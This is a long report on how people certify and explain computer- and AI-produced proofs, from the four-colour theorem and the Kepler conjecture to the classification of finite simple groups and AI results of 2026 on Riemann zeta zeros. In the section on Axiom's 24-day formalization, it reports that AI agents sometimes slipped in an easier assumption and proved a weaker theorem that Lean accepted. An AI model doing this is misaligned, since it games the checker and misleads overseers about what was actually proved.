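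*A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) offers a more promising route to an explanation. It attaches algebraic objects to a network, using ideas from physics, and gives the first new proof in 111 years that Birkhoff's diamond is reducible. The proof required a supercomputer, and repeating the calculation for the other 632 arrangements would prove the theorem again without any new theory. But if the method also worked for a single dot with five neighbours, it would complete Kempe's original argument, and the list would shrink from 633 arrangements to three. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have done this, and that case might still need a large computation.

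Graph theorists use the four-colour theorem to prove other results. In 1993, for example, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove that five colours are enough for any network that cannot be reduced to six mutually joined dots by deleting and shrinking lines. People have followed the written part of the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem, but nobody has gone through all the colourings by hand or is likely to.

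It is harder to say whether the theorem is explained. Experts know the strategy well enough to have rebuilt the proof several times, which is more than anyone could do for the Riemann proof in November 2026. But they can't say why the list comes out complete. The best answer so far is statistical. The more dots an arrangement has inside its ring, the more room there is for swaps, and the more likely it is to be reducible. Appel and Haken therefore expected a complete list to exist before they found one. This argument makes the theorem look very likely, but checking that it is true still requires running the programs.

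### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Tymoczko argued that the Appel–Haken proof changed the kind of knowledge mathematics provides. A traditional proof, he wrote, is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. The Appel–Haken proof is not surveyable, because nobody can read through all the reducibility calculations. Mathematicians accept the reported results because they believe the computer and its program worked properly, and their evidence for that comes from engineering and experience. So either the theorem has no proof, or mathematicians must accept proofs that rest partly on a kind of experiment.

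Tymoczko illustrated this with imaginary Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon's results always hold up, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same logical form. We have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds are empirical.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps us check whether it is valid, but isn't part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers change how people check proofs but not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that the proof of the four-colour theorem depends on empirical assumptions but denied that this was new. Anyone who multiplies two large numbers in a proof assumes that they, or their calculator, did it correctly.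 Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people may accept what an apparently reliable source presents as true unless they have a reason for doubt, so using a computer need not make their knowledge empirical.

Detlefsen and Luker's reply seems the strongest, because ordinary proofs also depend on fallible readers, memories and referees. Gonthier's formal proof supports Teller too, since it gave people much better reason to believe the theorem without making the calculations any more surveyable. But neither reply explains why four colours are enough. Tymoczko's worry about certainty has largely gone, though people still can't take in the whole proof.

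### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pile of oranges or cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. (Balls stacked directly above one another in a cubic grid fill only about 52%.)

The claim is hard to prove because balls can be packed more densely in one place than the claimed maximum for all of space. If twelve balls touch a central one, with their centres at the corners of a regular icosahedron, the region closer to the central ball than to any other is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball fills about 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so this arrangement can't be repeated everywhere, but a proof must show that lower density nearby offsets every such local gain.

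The Hungarian geometer László Fejes Tóth suggested in 1953 that a finite calculation could settle the matter. Thomas Hales announced such a calculation in August 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. In outline, it works like this:

1. Hales defined a score for each ball, based on the positions of the balls near it, in such a way that losses nearby offset gains like the dodecahedron's.
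2. If no ball can have a higher score than one in the cannonball pile, the conjecture follows.
3. Any cluster with a score that high corresponds to a network on a sphere. A program listed every network with the necessary properties, about 5,000 of them.
4. For each network, other programs solved optimization problems, about 100,000 in all, to show that the score stays below the limit. The exceptions were the cannonball pile and a close relative with the same density.

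The proof came to about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave it to twelve referees. After four years their chairman, László's son Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that they would not be able to do so in the future either, because "they have run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the written part in 2005.

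Hales wanted more than 99 per cent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. He first rewrote the argument as a blueprint that other people could formalize in pieces. Tobias Nipkow and colleagues in Munich confirmed that Hales's list of networks was complete and cut it from 5,128 to 2,771. The team finished on 10 August 2014. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the project took about 500,000 lines and 20 person-years of work over eleven calendar years.

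Few later theorems depend on the Kepler conjecture, although the methods of its proof helped Hales and Sean McLaughlin show that, in any packing of equal balls, the Voronoi cell around each ball has at least the volume of a regular dodecahedron circumscribed about that ball. The referees followed much of the text, and the Flyspeck team divided the revised argument among its members, but only machines have gone through the calculations.

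The eight-dimensional version of the problem shows what an explanation might look like. Maryna Viazovska solved it in 2016 with a proof of about twenty pages. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that a function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density of any packing, and Viazovska found a function whose limit equals the density of the best known packing. In three dimensions the same method gives a limit of about 78%, well above the true maximum of 74.05%, so her explanation doesn't carry over.

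### What the classification of finite simple groups classifies

People originally proved the classification of finite simple groups, mostly without computers. A group is a collection of transformations that contains the inverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same.

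Such a group can often be split into smaller ones. The cube has three axes through the centres of opposite faces. Four of its 24 rotations leave every axis in place (the half-turn about each axis and the rotation that does nothing). The 24 rotations rearrange the axes in all six possible ways, so the group splits into a group of four and a group of six. These split further into pieces with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements. A group that can't be split is called simple, and a finite group always has the same simple pieces, however one splits it.

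This resembles splitting a number into primes, except that the pieces do not determine the group. The 24 rotations of a regular 24-sided polygon split into the same four pieces, although they form a quite different group. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron don't split at all.

The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of these families:

- the rotations of a regular polygon with a prime number of sides;
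- the even rearrangements of five or more objects, meaning those that consist of an even number of swaps;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, which one can build from matrices over finite fields;
- 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

Mathematicians use the list constantly, because it lets them prove a statement about all finite groups by reducing it to the simple ones and going through the families. Suppose, for example, that a collection of shuffles of a 52-card deck forms a group, and that for any six cards and any six places, in any order, some shuffle in the collection sends those cards to those places. The collection must then contain at least half of all possible shuffles. The only known proof of this uses the classification. Nie and colleagues also mention applications in number theory, geometry and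 combinatorics.

### Fifteen thousand pages

In 1954 the German-American algebraist Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups by studying the centralizers of their involutions. An involution is a transformation that undoes itself when repeated, and its centralizer consists of the members of the group that give the same result whether done before or after it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite simple group other than the polygon rotations has an even number of elements. Each of these groups therefore contains an involution, which gives Brauer's method a starting point.

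Daniel Gorenstein, an American group theorist, laid out a sixteen-step programme for the rest in 1972 and announced in 1983 that it was complete. By then about a hundred mathematicians had written some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Some people put the page count closer to 10,000, according to Scientific American.

The announcement was premature because the proof was incomplete for the quasithin groups, a class of relatively small groups on which the main methods fail. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript about them but never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed this case in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. A few years later, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon proved another case that had been omitted.

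Gorenstein, Solomon and Richard Lyons had already begun writing a second version of the proof in the 1980s, to put it in one place in about 5,000 pages. Gorenstein died in 1992. Thomas (2015), in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, found the second version still only partly finished, and ten volumes were in print by 2023. In the meantime, Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published a 350-page outline as a guide. Few young mathematicians were entering the subject, partly because Gorenstein's announcement had made it look finished. The historian Alma Steingart argued in 2012 that much of the proof depended on know-how that specialists passed on in person and that could disappear with them.

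Nobody has claimed to have followed every page of the classification's proof. The hundred or so authors and their referees followed it between them, though the quasithin case shows that they could be wrong about whether a part was finished. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that any account of how mathematicians know the theorem has to refer to the community. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* predicts that the most sophisticated future proofs will be fully understood only by a "collective mind" that relies heavily on AI tools. The classification was already close to being understood in this collective way decades earlier, without AI tools.

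### Axiom's 24 days

In a November 2024 Lean discussion on Zulip, one participant said the classification was too long for people to have any hope of formalizing it. The participant suggested it as a standard challenge for AI, because its arguments need much less machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team led by Gonthier had spent six years formalizing the Feit–Thompson theorem alone. Nie and colleagues at Tsinghua University used AI agents to formalize that theorem and several later parts of the classification in about seven months. They reported more than 994,000 lines in August 2026.

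Axiom Math formalized the rest in October. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the company divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks and set dozens of AI agents to work on them from 2 October. The finished code has about 43.1 million lines, about 1.2 million of them from the Tsinghua project, and is two and a half times as long as the Riemann proof.

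Early in the work, agents asked to prove a theorem sometimes added an assumption that made it easier and proved that version instead. Lean accepted the result because the weaker theorem was true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions. On 13 October the agents produced code all day but finished only one of their main tasks. The staff responded by breaking the remaining problems into smaller pieces and requiring the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

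Formalization also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the literature. In one lemma, Aschbacher and Smith state that two quantities are equal. The agents found a group in which one of them is 1, although the lemma requires it to be 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true, but later steps used the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the cases this left open.

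### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026) explains for outsiders in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A normal subgroup is a part along which a group can split, like the four rotations that leave each of the cube's axes in place. A group is unbalanced if, for some involution, the largest normal subgroup of the centralizer with an odd number of elements isn't contained in the largest such subgroup of the whole group.

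For example, take the group of even rearrangements of seven cards and the involution that swaps card 1 with 2 and card 3 with 4. The three rearrangements that cycle cards 5, 6 and 7, counting the one that moves nothing, commute with this involution and form a normal subgroup of its centralizer. The whole group is simple, so its largest normal subgroup of odd size contains only the rearrangement that moves nothing. The group is therefore unbalanced, and the theorem classifies such groups.

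Walter assumed that a certain operation on groups in a particular family always leads back to that family. For a counterexample, take two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over the field with 49 elements, treating a matrix and its negative as the same. Raising every entry to the 7th power is the same kind of map as the one in Weil's proof for curves. It is an involution because doing it twice gives the 49th power, which changes nothing in that field. The simple group that appears in its centralizer comes from matrices over the field with seven elements and lies outside Walter's family.

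The theorem was still true, but the team needed a different proof. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976. The agents then constructed and formalized a new result about when simple groups of this kind carry over from one subgroup to another. After the formal proof was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument in the older literature that does not need the new result.

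Walter's mistake stayed in the literature for forty years while mathematicians relied on the classification. Either nobody had checked that step closely, or those who did had missed the exception. But the repair shows that the surviving experts understand the proof well, because when one part failed they could suggest where to look for a replacement.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives future readers a map of the proof as well as a formal check of it. Readers can use the map to trace which earlier results any step depends on, across 715 papers and books. This could make it easier to recover the know-how that Steingart worried would be lost. According to 机器之心, the project's own team assessed its review status, so Buzzard's concern about the definitions remains open.

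Neither the map nor the 15,000 pages give a simple reason why the list ends where it does. Experts can explain the overall strategy and why large groups tend to be of Lie type. The sporadic groups are harder to account for. Twenty of the 26, including the Monster, arise from subgroups of the Monster, which is connected with modular functions. Robert Griess, who constructed the Monster, named the other six the pariahs. Mathematicians know the sporadic groups belong on the list because each one exists and the case analysis rules out any others.

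## Other AI proofs of 2026 and how soon people understood them

Specialists have spent decades looking for simple reasons behind the four-colour theorem and the list of finite simple groups. The AI proofs of 2026 are only months old, but people have already reworked a few of them into arguments they can explain. The best documented case is a theorem about the zeta function that Anthropic released three months before the Riemann proof.

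### Two thirds of the zeros

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them do, and later mathematicians raised the proven share to a third in 1974, two fifths in 1989 and 41.6% by 2020. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised it to 67.2%. These figures are lower limits, so the remaining third may also lie on the line.

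The figure of two thirds dates from 1973, when Hugh Montgomery proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that the function's slope there is not zero. From 2022 on, several number theorists made explicit that part of his proof does not need the hypothesis. In *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, Goldston and Suriajaya (2025) showed that if the rest could also be proved without it, two thirds of the zeros would be simple and on the critical line. So experts knew which step was missing before Claude supplied it.

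Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, started from Weil's explicit formula, which links the zeros to the primes. Call the number of zeros at heights between *T* and 2*T* *N*. The formula gives a square table with about *N* rows, which one can work out either from the zeros or from the primes. The primes show that the table's eigenvalues add up to about *N* and that their squares add up to about 4*N*/3. (The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the entries. The table with rows 2, 1 and 1, 2 has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and both totals are 10.)

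The zeros show where the eigenvalues come from:

- A simple zero on the critical line contributes an eigenvalue of 1.
- A double zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 2.
- Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs. Each pair contributes a positive and a negative eigenvalue that add up to 2, so the positive one is at least 2.

A simple zero on the line therefore adds 1 to the total of the squares, and every other zero adds at least 2. Suppose there are twelve zeros, so the total is 16. Six simple zeros on the line and three mirror-image pairs would give at least 6 + 12 = 18, which is more than 16. Eight simple zeros on the line and two pairs can give exactly 16. So at least eight of the twelve zeros, or two thirds, must be simple and on the line.

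This count ignores the overlap between the contributions of different zeros. On the line, overlaps can only increase the total of the squares, so Montgomery's argument works if the Riemann hypothesis holds. Off the line, the negative eigenvalues can cancel part of the other contributions. Claude's new step was an inequality that makes the count work by limiting this cancellation, which it does by matching the eigenvalues of the overlapping parts in order of size. After that, the proof needs only the fact that (*x* − 1)² and (*x* − 2)² are never negative.

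A better choice of test functions lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which raises the share to 2 − 1.3275, or 67.25%. The method cannot get past about 68.2%. It also cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the facts it uses also hold for some functions related to the zeta function that have zeros off the line. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the November proof derives from Stepanov's method.

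### How Claude found the proof and who checked it

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session, Claude tried about 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, at the start of August, it directed about 60 subagents, copies of itself working on separate tasks. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (fragments of text) of output, and Sumner mostly sent encouragement.

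Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the transcript of a subagent that spent three and a half hours trying to limit the number of negative eigenvalues. When that failed, it counted the positive ones instead, which led to the theorem. If the eigenvalues add up to *N* and their squares to 4*N*/3, at least 3*N*/4 of them must be positive. A mirror-image pair contains two zeros but contributes only one positive eigenvalue, so there can be at most *N*/4 such pairs, and at least half the zeros are on the line. The next morning another subagent found the inequality that improved one half to two thirds.

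Claude sent the claims to other subagents, each told to look for a particular kind of mistake. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) reports that after ten such passes, Claude judged that the argument needed "a human analytic number theorist".

Four human experts helped check the paper. Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, specialists in the zeros of the zeta function, read it on short notice and commented on it. Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ralph Furman studied it in detail. The first version, dated 10 August, ran to about 35 pages. The revision of 11 August, which also names Claude as its author, was about half as long and credited Furman and Alpöge with an independent re-derivation. By 21 August the two had added their names to the paper and taken responsibility for its content, noting that Claude had discovered and written the argument.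 A Lean proof accompanied the paper.

Within two weeks of its release, the proof had been both certified and followed, in this report's terms. It was less clear whether people outside Anthropic could explain it, because the only two people who said they had gone through every part worked for the company.

### Lamzouri's second proof

About three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri of the Université de Lorraine gave a special talk on the theorem at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. In his abstract for the talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, he described Claude's argument as technically intricate, with a main mechanism that was "not transparent". He therefore presented a shorter proof of his own instead.

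Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, drops the table altogether. He attaches a short wave to each zero and uses one inequality about these waves:

number of simple zeros on the line ≥ 2*N* − the sum of *K*² over all pairs of zeros.

Here *N* is the number of zeros up to some height, and *K* depends on the difference between the two zeros in a pair and equals 1 when they coincide. The form of Montgomery's theorem that does not assume the Riemann hypothesis gives about 1.3275*N* for the sum, and the 67.25% follows immediately. Both proofs give the same number because they reduce to the same sum over pairs.

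Lamzouri's version also led to new results, as the picture of the odd numbers did. It showed that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both, and that if only 67.25% of the zeros were simple, almost all of them would have to be on the line. Neither result was in Claude's paper. Six specialists, including Conrey and Goldston, read a draft, and Axiom's AI system wrote a formal proof of the key inequality.

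Others had begun even sooner. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) cites an improvement to 67.3% that someone posted on 11 August, a day after the first version of Claude's paper. In September, *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) studied the same questions for short stretches of the line. In October, *More than 8/9 zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raised Lamzouri's 88.76% to more than 88.88%.

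This is fast compared with Heegner's proof, which no one read carefully for 14 years. It helped that Claude's paper was short and relied on Montgomery's work, which specialists had known for fifty years.

The theorem did not stay a record for long. Since November mathematicians have known that every zero is on the critical line, so the only question left is how many are simple. Lamzouri mentions in a survey of earlier work that Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown had proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least 19/27 (70.4%) of the zeros are simple. Their result now holds without any assumption.

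### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, each such point has twelve others at distance 1, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and there are about 6*n* pairs. Making the grid finer as *n* grows gives totals that grow slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

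On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this, with a family of arrangements that reaches *n*^(1+δ) for some fixed δ. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, outside mathematicians had received the proof privately and wrote a 19-page companion paper. Will Sawin then worked out a value for the exponent. Mentat's *The redemption proof* reports that nine mathematicians verified the result, including Thomas Bloom, who runs the main archive of Erdős's problems. In October 2025 Bloom had pointed out that an OpenAI model had only found published solutions to ten problems the company said it had solved.

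The public had an explanation almost as soon as it had the theorem because experts had worked on it beforehand, so the dates don't show how long the experts needed. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports a follow-up a week later, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions further developments. As with the zeta zeros, people used the argument soon after they saw it.

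### Fluids and quantum queries

One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down after a finite time. Willison (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to resolve the problem. It is less clear how much of the argument outside mathematicians have explained.

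Willison also quoted Terence Tao's complaint that a rumour about a project can now be enough for others to solve its central problem with AI systems before the people who began the project have had time to develop it fully. Tao feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, reversing a long tradition of open science. The Equational Theories Project had a small version of this problem when quick automated proofs removed the reason to look for readable ones.

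The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much a quantum computer gains by reading its input in superposition. If it reads the input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input's bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, some bit has a noticeable influence on its value. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one on most inputs. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats the process with the simpler polynomial that results.

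The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. Its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). That same month, Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

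### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of proofs. Press counts vary, but OpenAI counts 372 results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). They fill 722 papers, since one problem can have several. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

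Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the release came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended theorems. Buzzard later found about 38 that did not. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

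Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 372 results people have explained, but the share is probably small. The model averaged about three hours of ordinary computing per result, whereas Lamzouri took about three weeks to re-derive a single theorem. At that rate, one person would need 21 years for all 372. Mathematicians could easily share that much work, but only if the right specialists wanted to do it.

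OpenAI also made the work of understanding harder than necessary. It published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so readers of the others cannot see which ideas the model tried first or why it dropped them. Researchers also objected that the model was closed, so they cannot ask it to explain its proof, whereas Heegner's readers could have written to him.

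The result closest to the Riemann hypothesis was a 199-page proof that the zeta function and every Dirichlet L-function have no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Because the zeros in the critical strip are symmetric, none have real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros. The theorem also lowers the bound on the error in the estimate for the number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8).

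This theorem was quick to certify because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. Experts also saw its importance quickly. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who published a short digest of several results two days after the release and described the theorem as a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Four other papers in the release cite it. But 45 days later the Riemann proof made it a special case of a stronger theorem, so specialists now have less reason to work through its 199 pages.

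Another paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. The paper has 62 pages, but a reader who wants to understand the answer also has to understand two other new papers from the same release, because the proof depends on them. Nobody had confirmed either of those when Leech and colleagues wrote.

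### Short proofs on familiar ground

People quickly explained the theorem on zeta zeros and the unit distance result, and both explanations were short. Claude's revised paper had fewer than twenty pages, and the companion paper on unit distances had nineteen. The longer October proofs mostly had certificates and brief digests. Length clearly matters, if only because a specialist can read twenty pages in an afternoon and decide whether to spend a month on them.

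A short proof is not always easy to explain. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture was about fifteen equations long, and experts who studied it still gained little insight. With the August theorem, it also helped that Goldston and Suriajaya had already identified the step missing from Montgomery's argument, so specialists knew what Claude's inequality was for when it appeared. Lamzouri could discard the whole table and keep the sum over pairs because he recognized which part was new and which was Montgomery's. De Branges's readers in Leningrad could cut his 400 pages for the same reason.

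These two advantages are hard to separate from a third, which is attention. Claude's theorem was about the most famous function in mathematics, and Anthropic had asked two leading experts to read the paper. OpenAI had also shown the unit distance proof to mathematicians before announcing it. Most of the 372 October results had no such readers arranged in advance, and some may be just as easy to explain once a specialist takes an interest. Proofs that rest on other unread proofs are harder to explain, because even an interested specialist cannot begin with the new idea alone.

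## Explaining the Riemann proof: the first weeks

Lamzouri took about three weeks to turn Claude's August theorem into an argument that other specialists could build on. Two weeks after Alpöge's release, nobody had done the same for the Riemann proof, though many people were trying. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 89 preprints in the first six days, nine of them about verifying the code. By early December 2026 mathematicians could describe the route of the argument and had fully explained its last part. They understood much less about the long estimate that the rest depends on.

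### The prime sum at the centre

The proof is about one weighted sum. For a number *X*, it is the total of log *p* × (*X*/*n* − 1) over every prime power *n* up to *X* (2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and so on), where *p* is the prime of which *n* is a power. *G*(*X*) is this sum minus the smooth estimate *X* log *X* − (1 + γ)*X*, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. At *X* = 10 the sum is 9.11 and the estimate is 7.25, so *G* is 1.86.

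*G* has an exact formula, like Riemann's for the number of primes. It consists of the constant log 2π (about 1.84), a wave for each non-trivial zero, and a tiny correction from the trivial zeros. If every non-trivial zero has real part 1/2, the waves together never exceed 0.0462 × √*X*. At *X* = one million, that limit is about 46, while the sum itself is about 12.2 million.

To prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough to show that *G* never gets much bigger than √*X*, without also showing that it never falls far below −√*X*. Such a one-sided bound can come from a whole number that has many prime factors but isn't very large.

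Factorials give a crude example. The number 10! is 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7, and its logarithm is 15.1. The exponent of each prime *p* counts the multiples of *p*, *p*², *p*³ and so on up to 10. So log 10! is the sum, over prime powers *n*, of log *p* times the whole-number part of 10/*n*. Rounding down loses less than 1, so the weighted sum must be below 15.1. It is 9.11. For large *X* this argument shows that *G* is at most about 0.577 × *X*. At one million that is 577,000, but the Riemann hypothesis requires 46. The difficult part of the 2026 proof is finding numbers that give an almost perfect bound.

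### From the bound to the critical line

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. The first step bounds a suitable combination of sums like *G* by *X*^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds for every *X* in certain long windows, each running from some number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to 1,000,000. These windows can start arbitrarily far out.

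The second step takes the Mellin transform of *G*(*x*), which multiplies it by *x*^(−*s*−1) and integrates over *x* from 1 to infinity. The result is a function of the complex number *s*. A wave *x*^ρ from a zero ρ contributes 1/(*s* − ρ), which has a pole at *s* = ρ, meaning that it becomes infinite there.

It is easiest to see why the bound forbids poles if we suppose that *G*(*x*) is below *x*^0.6 for all large *x*, without gaps:

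1. The difference *x*^0.6 − *G*(*x*) is then never negative, apart from an early stretch that cannot produce a pole.
2. The transform of a function that is never negative is at least as large at a real *s* as at any point directly above or below it. At a complex *s* the contributions point in different directions and partly cancel.
3. A pole at 0.8 + 100*i* would therefore force the transform to become infinite at 0.8 or at some real number to the right of it.
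4. But ζ has no zeros on the real axis between 0 and 1, and the transform is finite at every real number above 0.6. So no zero has real part above 0.6.

The actual bound has gaps between its windows, so the proof differentiates the transform many times. Each differentiation multiplies the integrand by another factor of log *x* (up to sign), which shifts its weight towards larger *x*. With the right number of differentiations, almost all the weight falls inside one window. Letting the exponent approach 1/2 then rules out any zeros to the right of the critical line.

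The last step is short. The functional equation, which relates ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*), makes the nontrivial zeros symmetric about the critical line, so ruling them out on the right also rules them out on the left.

Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offers a simpler version of this half of the argument, dated 2 December. Holtz needs only an average of the bound at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, instead of windows. These numbers become sparse, but the proportional gap between neighbours shrinks (it is about 4% at 100⁴), so the samples still pick up the waves that matter.

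Holtz's sum includes only the inert primes of a field, which are those that remain prime there. In the field of numbers *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* rational, 3 is inert, but 5 splits as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Restricting the sum to inert primes brings in a second L-function with the opposite sign. If ζ and that L-function had a zero in common, the two resulting poles could cancel, and the sum would not detect the zero. Holtz uses an established inequality, the quadratic large sieve, to find a version of the sum in which the poles do not cancel.

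### Theta lifts in place of multiplicity

Stepanov's proof for curves relies on a polynomial of fairly low degree that has zeros of high order *l* at the points to be counted. Dividing the degree by *l* makes the error small. To copy this for primes, one replaces the polynomial with a number:

| Stepanov's proof for curves | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|
| A polynomial that isn't zero | A determinant that isn't zero |
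| Zeros of high order at the counted points | Divisibility by high powers of the primes |
| The degree of the polynomial | The size of the number |
| Order *l* of about √*p* | A chain of about √*X* theta lifts |

Stepanov could force zeros of high order because polynomials have derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and Alpöge described finding multiplicity among them as something like differentiating them.

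Theta functions get around this. The simplest is 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, where the exponents are the squares. Setting *q* = *e*^(*iπz*) turns it into a function of *z* with a symmetry between *z* and −1/*z*. Riemann used this symmetry in 1859 to prove the functional equation. Theta functions vary smoothly, so one can differentiate them.

Some theta functions belong to elliptic curves with an extra symmetry, such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, where replacing *x* by −*x* and *y* by *iy* leaves the equation unchanged. After division by a suitable constant, the derivatives of these functions at 0 are algebraic numbers, which have prime factors much as whole numbers do. According to the timeline that Claude compiled for Alpöge, the two found on 9 October that the *a*th derivative, scaled this way, is divisible by roughly the (*a*/*p*)th power of each inert prime *p*. The factorial *a*! is divisible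 by roughly the same power of every prime *p*, inert or not.

A theta lift uses a theta function of two variables, *x* and *y*, with one kind of symmetry in *x* and another in *y*. Multiplying an automorphic form *f*(*x*) by the theta function and integrating over *x* gives an automorphic form in *y* with the second kind of symmetry. This is like multiplying a list of numbers by a table to get a new list. In a chain of lifts, the result of each lift is the input to the next. By Alpöge's account, he and Claude first found the equivalent of a double zero, then realized that each further lift would add to the multiplicity.

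The √*X* repetitions that Claude suggested to Alpöge are the lifts in this chain, about a thousand when *X* is one million. By analogy with Stepanov's proof, this length should balance two errors. Suppose that a fixed overhead of size *X* is divided among *M* repetitions, which add an error of size *M*. The total is then *X*/*M* + *M*. When *X* is one million, a chain of either 100 or 10,000 lifts gives a total of 10,100, while a chain of 1,000 gives the minimum, 2,000. That is twice √*X*, which is about the size the Riemann hypothesis allows. The real error terms are more complicated, which is why the bound in Naskręcki's atlas includes the small extra exponent 9ε.

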